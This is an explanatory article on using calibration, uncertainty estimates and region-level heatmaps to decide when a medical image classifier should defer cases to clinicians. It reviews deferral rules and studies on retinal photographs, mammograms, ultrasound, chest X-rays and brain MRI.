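# Deferring uncertain medical image classifications to clinicians: region-level confidence as a guide to human review

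## Classifiers, heatmaps and uncertainty: the basic ideas

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the retina, to one of a fixed set of classes, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from images that people have labelled. Because classifiers make mistakes, some systems use deferral, passing doubtful cases to a clinician instead of acting on the software's classification. The decision to defer usually depends on a single confidence score for the whole image. Researchers have proposed also estimating how much to trust each region of the image. They hope these regional estimates will help identify the cases that need a clinician and show the clinician where to look.

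Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray through such a classifier, and the software returns the class "pneumonia", a score of 0.82 and a heatmap with a warm patch over the lower right lung. The class is the label with the highest score, and the score measures how strongly the network favours that label over the alternatives. The heatmap, or saliency map, scores each part of the image by its influence on the network's output. These outputs do not show that there is an 82% chance of pneumonia in the lower right lung, though a radiologist could easily read them that way. Something other than diseased lung can also strongly influence the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, 2026) describes models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A drain is a good clue in the training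 data, but it cannot help a model detect pneumothorax in a patient who has not been treated yet.

### What the score means

Before it gives a score, the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2.0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for no pneumonia, the pneumonia score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, but the formula guarantees this for any logits, so the network would also return such scores for a photograph of a bicycle. The score also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling both raises it to 0.95 without changing the predicted class. Only by checking scores against past cases with known diagnoses can we tell whether 0.82 or 0.95 is closer to the true probability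 of pneumonia.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread the softmax output as the model's confidence. They sketched a two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data still gets a score of 1.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

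$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence.

Suppose the hospital checks 200 old X-rays against the final diagnosis. The classifier gave 100 of them a score of 0.9 and got 75 right; it gave the other 100 a score of 0.6 and got 60 right. The scores of 0.6 are well calibrated, and the scores of 0.9 are 0.15 too high. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the cases: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

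Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 tended to be overconfident. They also showed that this can often be corrected with temperature scaling, a simple method that divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out cases. This changes the scores but not the predicted class. The finding about overconfidence is old and does not establish how any particular product behaves. A more lasting concern is that a model calibrated on one kind of data may be poorly calibrated on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data became less like the training data. A hospital with a different scanner should probably check the model's calibration on its own images.

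Deferral depends less on calibration than on how well the scores rank cases. A classifier that gives every image a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which images a person should see. The miscalibrated classifier above does better because its 0.9 group is more accurate than its 0.6 group. Sending the least certain tenth of cases to a radiologist only requires scores that rank cases by how likely the classifier is to be right.

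### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure about an X-ray because the patient moved and blurred the image, or because it contains a shadow that experienced radiologists would disagree about. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself. More training images would not remove it. A classifier can also be unsure because the X-ray shows a child and its training set held only adults. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, point out that aleatoric uncertainty alone will not identify images unlike the training data. The softmax output of an ordinary classifier captures only aleatoric uncertainty, according to Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation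 in Medical Image Classification*, so it may miss such images.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires several plausible versions of the model. Their predictions for this X-ray should be similar if the training data are enough to determine the answer, and should differ if they are not. In theory, one would average the predictions from every setting of the network's parameters, weighting each by how well it fits the training data. Nobody can do this exactly for a deep network, so researchers use approximations. Kurz and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of medical image classification and found that two approximations were the most common.

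**Monte Carlo dropout** estimates uncertainty using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time, then take the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

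**Deep ensembles** require more computation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data. Each network starts from different random parameters and receives the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predicted probabilities.

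Repeated predictions also allow a rough split between the two kinds of uncertainty. The split uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are level. Write $p_m$ for the prediction of network $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar{p}$ for the average prediction. Then

$$\text{total} = H(\bar{p}), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}.$$

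Here are two invented patients and an ensemble of five, with natural logarithms:

| | Pneumonia scores | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Patient B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Both patients have the same average score and total uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, compares situations like patient A's to several doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis. Patient B's situation is like having doctors who are each quite sure but contradict one another. A sharper image might help with patient A. Patient B's problem is in the networks, and training them on more cases like this one might fix it.

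In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on lung CT, head-and-neck MRI and retinal photographs. The measure that theory recommends for a task usually did best, and ensembles did particularly well. But the methods did not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, detecting unfamiliar images should depend only on the epistemic method, but outside the ensembles the choice of aleatoric method also affected the results. Labels such as "epistemic" on a clinical display therefore deserve some caution.

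Networks can agree and still be wrong, whichever formula is used to measure their uncertainty. Five networks trained on the same X-rays can all learn the same shortcut, such as the chest drain, and return the same wrong answer, so their epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to make a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position $(i, j)$.

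Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight for the class of interest $c$. The weight is the average, over all $Z$ positions in the grid, of how much the class's logit $y^c$ would change if the value at that position rose slightly:

$$\alpha_k^c = \left( \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right) \Big/ Z$$

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets anything negative to zero, so that only positive influence on the class remains:

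$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The resulting map has the same grid as the feature maps, so it is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give a 14 by 14 grid for two networks popular at the time. With a 7 by 7 grid on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 224 / 7 = 32 pixels wide, and the whole map has 49 numbers. If the X-ray spans 35 centimetres of chest, each cell is 5 centimetres wide, so a 1-centimetre nodule can easily fit inside one. Display software stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends neighbouring cells. The smooth outline of the warm patch comes from this blending and does not trace the edge of anything in the lung.

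Computing the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel gives a finer map. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) did this for skin-lesion photographs in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. Their maps showed pixel-level detail but were noisy, and some highlighted hairs. They also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, which is reasonable for viewing, but the brightest spot is then only the brightest in that image and doesn't indicate how sure the network was. Laboratory tests have raised doubts about the accuracy of several kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM.

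### Four maps that look alike

A clinician may meet at least four kinds of coloured overlay, and on screen they are hard to tell apart.

| Map | Value at each place | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Influence on the score for a class | Which parts of the image raised this score? |
| Explanation-variability map | Change in the saliency value across plausible versions of the model | Is this part of the explanation stable? |
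| Uncertainty-attribution map | Contribution to the model's uncertainty about its classification | Which parts of the image make the classification doubtful? |
| Segmentation uncertainty map | Uncertainty about the label of that pixel | Where is the outline or tissue type in doubt? |

To make an explanation-variability map, one can run Grad-CAM on each of the repeated predictions from Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble and compute the spread of the saliency values in each cell. For example, five runs might give values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 for a cell in the lower right lung, and 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 and 0.9 for a cell near the collarbone. The explanation is stable in the first cell and unstable in the second, although a heatmap from a single run might show the second in bright red.

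An uncertainty-attribution map traces the uncertainty in a prediction back to the image. Selvaraju and colleagues note that $y^c$ in their formula can be any differentiable quantity, so it could be the entropy of the prediction. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that existing heatmaps do not indicate how reliable they are, and that existing uncertainty scores do not show where the uncertainty comes from.

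These two maps are easy to confuse, but they can highlight different places. Suppose the heatmaps from five networks all highlight the same shadow, but three networks classify it as pneumonia and two as an old scar. The explanation-variability map is dark over the shadow because the explanation is stable, but a good uncertainty-attribution map would be bright there because the shadow is the source of the conflicting classifications.

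The segmentation map comes from a model that labels every pixel, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue, so each pixel has its own probabilities and entropy. High values tend to lie along edges. Kendall and Gal saw aleatoric uncertainty rise at the boundaries of objects in street scenes, and *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) reports higher uncertainty along the borders of lesions on brain scans. A classifier that outputs one label for the whole X-ray does not produce probabilities for each pixel. Success with segmentation maps is therefore weak evidence for the explanation-variability and uncertainty-attribution maps, which have to be derived indirectly from a single label.

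### Choosing the case and finding the place

A region-level signal is any measure of confidence or agreement computed for part of an image rather than the whole. It has two possible uses, which require different evidence.

One use of the map is to decide whether a case needs review. The software reduces the map to one number, and the hospital sets a threshold and defers every case beyond it. This improves on an ordinary uncertainty score if the deferred cases contain more of the classifier's errors than that score would have caught. How the software calculates the number matters. Christensen and colleagues found that a plain average over the image tends to rise with the size of the segmented area, which could lead a system to flag every large lung nodule as unfamiliar and every small one as routine. They corrected for this by dividing by the length of the border.

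The other use is to show the clinician where to look, and the test is whether the highlighted region contains what the clinician needs to see. A signal can pass one test and fail the other. On a blurred X-ray, the explanation may be unstable across the whole image, which is a good reason to defer the case but doesn't show where the disease is. A heatmap that always highlights the lesion, whether the classifier is right or wrong, shows the clinician where to look but can't distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones.

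Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, propose using the stability of heatmaps to choose both cases for review and regions to examine within them. They ran Grad-CAM 20 times with dropout on each of 394 test brain scans and measured how well the resulting maps matched the ordinary one. The average rank correlation was 0.76 for correct classifications and 0.54 for wrong ones. This is encouraging for choosing cases, but a difference between averages is not yet a working deferral rule. They also suggest flagging uncertain regions for clinicians to examine more carefully, but don't report testing whether the unstable regions were the right ones to examine. They acknowledge that a network might consistently locate the relevant feature and still misclassify the image.

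Missed disease is the hardest case for using heatmaps to show radiologists where to look. If a small nodule has no effect on any version of the network, it changes neither the score nor the spread of scores across versions. The saliency map, the explanation-variability map and the uncertainty-attribution map would all be dark over the nodule.

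## Deferring on a single uncertainty score: the decision rule and its tests on stored images

The simplest deferral systems use one uncertainty score for the whole image, and any rule based on regional signals has to outperform them. Nearly all the evidence on single scores comes from simulations, in which researchers apply a deferral rule to stored images. In the more informative simulations, they also look up what clinicians had recorded for the cases the rule would have deferred.

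### Setting the threshold

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out the cost-based version, in which the classifier should abstain when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting.

In a hospital, rejecting a case means that a clinician reads it, and the clinician can be wrong too. Let an error cost $C$ and a review cost $R$. Let $h$ be the probability that the clinician errs, and $e(x)$ the probability that the model's classification of image $x$ is wrong. Acting on the model's classification has an expected cost of $C\,e(x)$, and deferring has an expected cost of $R + C\,h$. Deferring is cheaper when

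$$C\,e(x) > R + C\,h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad e(x) > h + \frac{R}{C}.$$

With $h = 0.04$, $R = 1$ and $C = 50$, an error counts 50 times as much as a review, and the threshold is 0.04 + 1/50 = 0.06. If the scores are well calibrated, $e(x)$ is one minus the top score, so the model's answer should go unreviewed only when its top score is at least 0.94. The X-ray with a pneumonia score of 0.82 goes to a radiologist, because accepting the model's answer has an expected loss of 0.18 × 50 = 9, compared with 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 for a review. With a score of 0.97, the expected loss from accepting the model's answer is only 1.5, so a review isn't worthwhile.

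If the clinician's error rate $h$ is 0.10, the threshold doubles to 0.12. Even if reviews were free, there would be no reason to defer to a clinician who is more likely to be wrong than the model.

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a miss, 10 to a false alarm, and 2 to a review, including the clinician's own expected errors. Let $p$ be the probability of disease. Reporting "no disease" is better than a review when 100$p$ < 2, or $p$ < 0.02. Reporting "disease" is better than a review when 10(1 − $p$) < 2, or $p$ > 0.80. The system sends every case in between to the clinician. It therefore needs two thresholds, at different distances from 0.5.

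The rule assumes that the scores are true probabilities. If an overconfident network gives cases a score of 0.95 but classifies only 85% of them correctly, the rule will keep cases that it should defer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Deferring a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain tenth, avoids the problem, but the hospital has no particular reason to think that a tenth is the right amount.

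### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without a clinician. Selective risk is the model's error rate on those cases. Suppose that, at some confidence threshold, the model keeps $k$ of $n$ cases and gets $w$ of those wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{w}{k}.$$

A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. A useful confidence score makes the risk fall as coverage falls.

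The curve has an obvious gap, which Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, pointed out at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2024. It ignores what happens to the deferred cases. They proposed a joint curve that adds the clinicians' errors on deferred cases to the model's errors on the rest, both as a share of all cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays, deferred in order of the model's uncertainty:

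| Share deferred | Model's errors on cases it keeps | Selective risk | Clinician's errors on deferred cases | Joint errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 40 | 5.0% | 26 | 66 |
| 40% | 16 | 2.7% | 40 | 56 |
| 60% | 6 | 1.5% | 48 | 54 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.0% | 54 | 56 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 60 | 60 |

The model and clinician together make the fewest errors when 60% of cases are deferred. Beyond that, errors rise because the clinician makes more mistakes than the model on the easiest cases. Selective risk keeps falling as more cases are deferred, so using it alone to set the deferral rate would leave the model deciding almost no cases.

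The deferral rate with the lowest total cost is different again. Deferring 60% of cases instead of 40% prevents two more errors, which saves 100 at the costs above, but the 200 extra reviews cost 200, so the hospital should stop at 40%. Chow's rule gives the same answer. The model errs on 5% of those 200 cases and the clinician on 4%, and the model's error rate of 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.06.

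### Retinal photographs, mammograms and ovarian scans

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) reported an influential early simulation in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained dropout networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and tested them on 53,576 photographs. Their uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the Monte Carlo dropout predictions. When they set aside the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. Setting aside a random 20% left it at about 87%.

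They also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.889 with no referral to 0.918 with 30% referred. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.936 to 0.968. The referrals also made some clinical sense, since at one threshold nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the images that were not referred.

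The ordinary softmax score did much worse. For mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of images was worse than referring at random. Dropout uncertainty did not reliably detect unfamiliar images. When Leibig and colleagues fed the networks 49,101 everyday photographs, the uncertainty scores on the harder task overlapped heavily with those for real retinas. A separate detector they built to recognise the network's usual internal features spotted the photographs more easily.

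That study included no clinicians' decisions, real or simulated, and excluded the referred images from the calculation. Five years later, a different team with the same first author added recorded human decisions. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1,193,197 mammography exams from eight German screening sites. The system classified an exam as normal if its cancer score was below a low threshold and as suspicious if the score was above a high one, and it left the rest to the radiologist. For those remaining exams, the simulation used the decision that a radiologist had made at the time.

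On two sites that the developers had not used for training, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams triaged as normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| AI with referral to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the exams where it was confident, and combining the two beat either alone. At a different threshold, the AI triaged 73.8% of exams, with no significant change in sensitivity and a gain of 2.5 points in specificity. At another, sensitivity rose by 6.1 points and specificity fell by 2.4.

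The data included only cancers that screening had found, which seriously limits what these gains show. The simulation cannot show how the system would handle cancers that both of the programme's radiologists missed. Vara, the company that developed the system, also funded the study. Evidence from live screening in Germany came later, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

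Google DeepMind (2023) took a similar approach with CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns from past cases when to rely on an existing AI model's output and when to defer to clinicians. In one scenario, it reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of stored UK mammograms without increasing the rate of missed cancers. The company described the settings it explored as "hypothetical medical settings". *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to staging liver fibrosis, and reported that the system cut the need for radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Deferral is worthwhile when clinicians and models have different strengths, and here radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis while the model was better at early fibrosis.

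The ovarian ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues is the most useful for showing that a system can defer too much. They had 17,119 images from 3,652 patients in eight countries, and about 14 doctors had assessed each exam, so they could estimate human error much better than most studies can. They compared seven ways of training or running the network. All the systems that combined a network with doctors beat both the doctors alone and the networks alone, but deferring more cases made the combined results worse past some point. The best deferral rate varied widely. One method for training an ensemble did best with 40% of cases deferred, while an ordinary network with temperature scaling did best with only 5%.

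No uncertainty method was clearly best, and the ordinary network's scores were competitive with those of the more elaborate methods. The best reported results are probably slightly optimistic, because the main test set had only 278 patients and the researchers reported, for each type of network, whichever uncertainty measure gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold. A hospital would have to choose its measure and threshold before seeing the results.

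### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats $h$ as a constant, but a clinician's chance of error depends on the image too. A radiologist may find a blurred X-ray just as hard as the network does. Learning to defer deals with this by training on images that have both a confirmed diagnosis and a clinician's reading. The aim is to defer when

$$e(x) > h(x) + \frac{R}{C},$$

where $h(x)$ is now the clinician's error probability on this particular image. If $h(x)$ is 0.20 for the X-ray with a score of 0.82, the threshold is 0.22 and the case stays with the model, whose error probability is 0.18. Neither reader is very reliable on this image, but paying for a review would not help.

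One common method gives the network an extra output for "defer", alongside its $K$ classes, and trains it to minimise

$$\ell = -\log s_y - \beta \log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where the $s$ values are softmax scores over all $K + 1$ outputs, $y$ is the true class and $\beta$ controls how readily the network defers. It defers when the "defer" output is the largest. To see what this does, suppose the true class probabilities for an image are $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The expected loss is smallest when $s_k = p_k/(1+\beta)$ and $s_{\text{defer}} = \beta/(1+\beta)$. So the ideal network defers whenever its highest class probability is below $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.94$, that is exactly the threshold from the worked example.

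With a constant $\beta$, the method learns nothing about the clinician. We can instead set $\beta$ to 1 on training images that the clinician read correctly and 0 on the others. The ideal network then defers when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri found that learned deferral worked better with uncertainty estimates as an input (*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, 2022). For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients, while learned deferral without the estimates had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score. F1 combines the share of disease cases found with the share of positive results that are correct.

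An independent comparison was much less favourable. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested two learned methods, including the one from Liu and colleagues, against five ways of thresholding an uncertainty estimate. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes, on the images that each method kept.

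Both learned methods started well and then got worse, one from about 15% deferral and the other from about 40%. The method from Liu and colleagues had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes to the deferral weight also caused large jumps in the deferral rate, and each new setting required training another model. For three of the uncertainty methods, accuracy on the kept images rose as more were deferred, as it should: the plain softmax score, a Bayesian neural network (which learns a range for each parameter instead of a single value) and SWAG, which samples plausible networks from around the end of a training run. These methods also had practical problems. For example, the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so close together that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal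 place.

Monte Carlo dropout did worst of the five, with accuracy falling steadily as more images were deferred. This is the reverse of the 2017 retinopathy result, where dropout worked and the softmax score did not. A likely reason is that the retinopathy networks had dropout after every convolutional layer, while Wundram and Baumgartner applied it only once, near the end of the network. If so, knowing that a deferral system uses Monte Carlo dropout is not enough to predict whether it will work.

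The comparison is also narrower than its title suggests. The losses that Wundram and Baumgartner used contain the true label and a constant weight, but no clinician's readings. In theory, at least one of the learned methods was therefore being trained toward the same rule as the simple threshold, only less reliably. The study shows that learning when to abstain is fragile, but it doesn't test whether a system can learn which cases a particular clinician reads well, which is the main attraction of learning to defer.

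### Unfamiliar images

Wundram and Baumgartner expected uncertainty estimates to be more reliable than learned deferral on images unlike the training data. They tested this by adding blur or random noise to the test photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked properly, and Liu and colleagues' method consistently deferred images it had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified.

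This supports their hypothesis, but only for artificial damage. They also tested photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, and none of the models classified these well enough to make a deferral test meaningful. This result is arguably more important, because if a classifier is close to useless on a hospital's equipment, a deferral rule can only help by deferring nearly every image.

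The ovarian study tested real changes of setting, and its results were more encouraging. Konuk and colleagues held out two hospitals in one test and 15 ultrasound devices in another. The network's advantage over the doctors disappeared in these tests, but the joint systems still did better than either alone. On the unseen devices, the joint systems gained about 4% in F1 score over both the doctors and the networks, and used 75% less of the doctors' time. The best systems generally deferred more cases in an unfamiliar setting, as one would hope. But a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital, which would need to collect some of its own cases with known diagnoses to set one.

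### Deferring with or without AI guidance

A clinician who receives a deferred case can read it unaided or see the AI's output first. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) includes this choice in its decision rule, which assigns each case to the AI, a radiologist working alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities.

Sun and colleagues' main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. Not every radiologist read every image, so they pooled the readings into two combined radiologists, one with AI assistance and one without. They used the 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, for which the AI also gave a probability. Accuracy was almost the same for the AI (0.920), the unaided radiologist (0.919) and the AI-guided radiologist (0.923). The new method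 reached 0.975 and deferred 38.2% of cases. Classic learning to defer, which lacks the guidance option, reached 0.920, the same as the AI alone.

Raising accuracy from 0.923 to 0.975 removes about two thirds of the errors, a large gain for a simple rule. The best version of the rule received the name of the finding and the AI's output. A version that received only the name of the finding also scored 0.975, and adding general image features to that version reduced accuracy to 0.944.

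A rule based only on the finding's name is a list of 14 entries, such as "use the AI for fractures", applied to every patient's X-ray. This may still be useful if some readers are much better at some findings, but it provides no evidence that the system can recognise a difficult image. It would also save less work than the deferral rate suggests. If 38.2% of decisions go to a radiologist under such a rule, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray to assess about five of the 14 findings.

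The small dataset is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, but each run only divided the same 324 images differently. The combined radiologist is also an average of several people's opinions, while a real deferred case would normally go to one person.

They repeated the test on two larger collections, with these accuracies:

| Dataset | Best single reader | Classic learning to defer | With the guidance option |
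| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collab-CXR | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.975 |
| CheXpert | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.969 |

Classic learning to defer beat the single readers on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, so its failure on Collab-CXR may partly reflect that dataset's small size. However, the two larger datasets contain no readings by AI-guided radiologists. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the guided radiologist by flipping correct answers at random, with a different probability for each finding. This makes error rates differ between findings, and the rule seems to exploit those differences. The results on these datasets show that the method can use such differences when they exist, but they are weak evidence that AI guidance helps real radiologists in this way.

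### Asking a model how confident it is

Users can get a confidence score more easily from vision-language models, which are chat systems that accept images, by asking for one. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested whether such scores are useful for deferral. They showed eight openly available models 3,888 slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident the model was from 0 to 100. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

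Each model's threshold was chosen to keep as many slices as possible while holding the error rate among them to a fixed limit. The choice was made using the correct answers, which favours the models. Even so, on the glioma patients' slices, no model could keep any slices at a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% and no other model kept more than 2.5%. Recalibrating the confidence would not help, because temperature scaling and similar methods don't change how the slices rank by confidence.

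The underlying problem is that the confidence mostly depended on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no tumour" it was 0.905, right or wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity. Let $c$ be the confidence, $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ be the share of "yes" answers. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average confidence in "yes" and "no" answers, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ the share of each that are right. Then

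$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,z) = \underbrace{q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{between answers}} + \underbrace{q\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no})}_{\text{within answers}}.$$

Only the within-answer part shows whether the model's confidence separates correct "yes" answers from wrong ones. The other part depends on the population being scanned. Among healthy volunteers every "yes" is wrong, so a model that is more confident when it answers "yes" is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Among the glioma patients, 70% of the slices showed a lesion or treatment-related change and "yes" was right more often than "no", so the same tendency makes confidence appear to track correctness. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two populations for all eight models.

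At a 20% error limit, accepting every answer of one type, regardless of confidence, would have kept more slices for two models than the best confidence threshold. For Gemma-4-12B, accepting every "yes" kept 51.9% of the slices, against 48.3% for the threshold. Confidence was also little help in flagging small lesions. Qwen3.6-27B was nearly twice as likely to detect the largest lesions as the smallest, but its average confidence only moved from 0.95 to 0.96.

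These models were fairly small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and none was trained specifically for this task, though one was a general medical version. The reference answers came from tumour outlines drawn on the full scan, so some slices counted as errors may be debatable. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues restricted the test to clearer cases for four of the models, the 5% result did not change. Some vision-language models may still be able to support deferral, but a hospital should test a model's stated confidence on its own patients before using it for this purpose.

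### Differences between patient groups

A threshold that works well on average can still work badly for some groups of patients. If the training set had few images from a group, the network may be more uncertain about those patients and defer more of them, so they wait longer for a result. Or it may misclassify them with low uncertainty, so it defers too few and nobody catches the errors. Average accuracy would not reveal either problem. To find them, we need the deferral rate and the error rates on kept and on deferred cases for each group.

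A model's positive answers can be less reliable where a disease is rarer, even if the model is equally good at recognising it in everyone. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated how often Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers would be wrong if fewer slices were abnormal. With 70% abnormal, 17% of the "yes" answers are wrong. With 10% abnormal, 81% are wrong, at the same sensitivity and specificity. The same arithmetic applies to two groups of patients with different rates of disease, so a rule that safely accepts positive results in one group could accept mostly false positives in the other.

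The mammography simulation is somewhat reassuring. Leibig and colleagues compared sensitivity across breast densities, lesion sizes and types of finding. The AI alone did worse than radiologists in several of these subgroups, while the referral system did not do significantly worse in any. However, the subgroups are mostly defined by tissue and tumour characteristics rather than social group, and the analysis covers how many cancers the system found, not how often it deferred.

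Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, studied the question directly on skin photographs, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. They trained a separate classifier for each group, then a network that chooses between these classifiers and a clinician without being told the patient's group. They scored the system with a version of AUC that falls when performance differs between groups, averaged over all coverage levels. On the skin photographs, with men and women as the groups, it scored 97.2, compared with 93.6 for an earlier fairness-aware deferral method and 90.6 for a standard one.

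The study simulated clinicians who made random errors at set rates. For three of the datasets, the rate was the same for every patient. For the mammograms, the researchers set clinicians' accuracy at 92% for women up to 55 and 98% for older women. The results can therefore show that the system adapts to this built-in gap, but not whether real clinicians have such gaps or how large they are. Zhang and colleagues say that the simulation is for comparing methods and is not a realistic model of clinicians.

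They point out in their theoretical analysis that deferral can at most give each patient the best available reader. If both the model and the clinicians are worse at reading images from one group, even a perfect deferral rule leaves that group with more errors than other groups.
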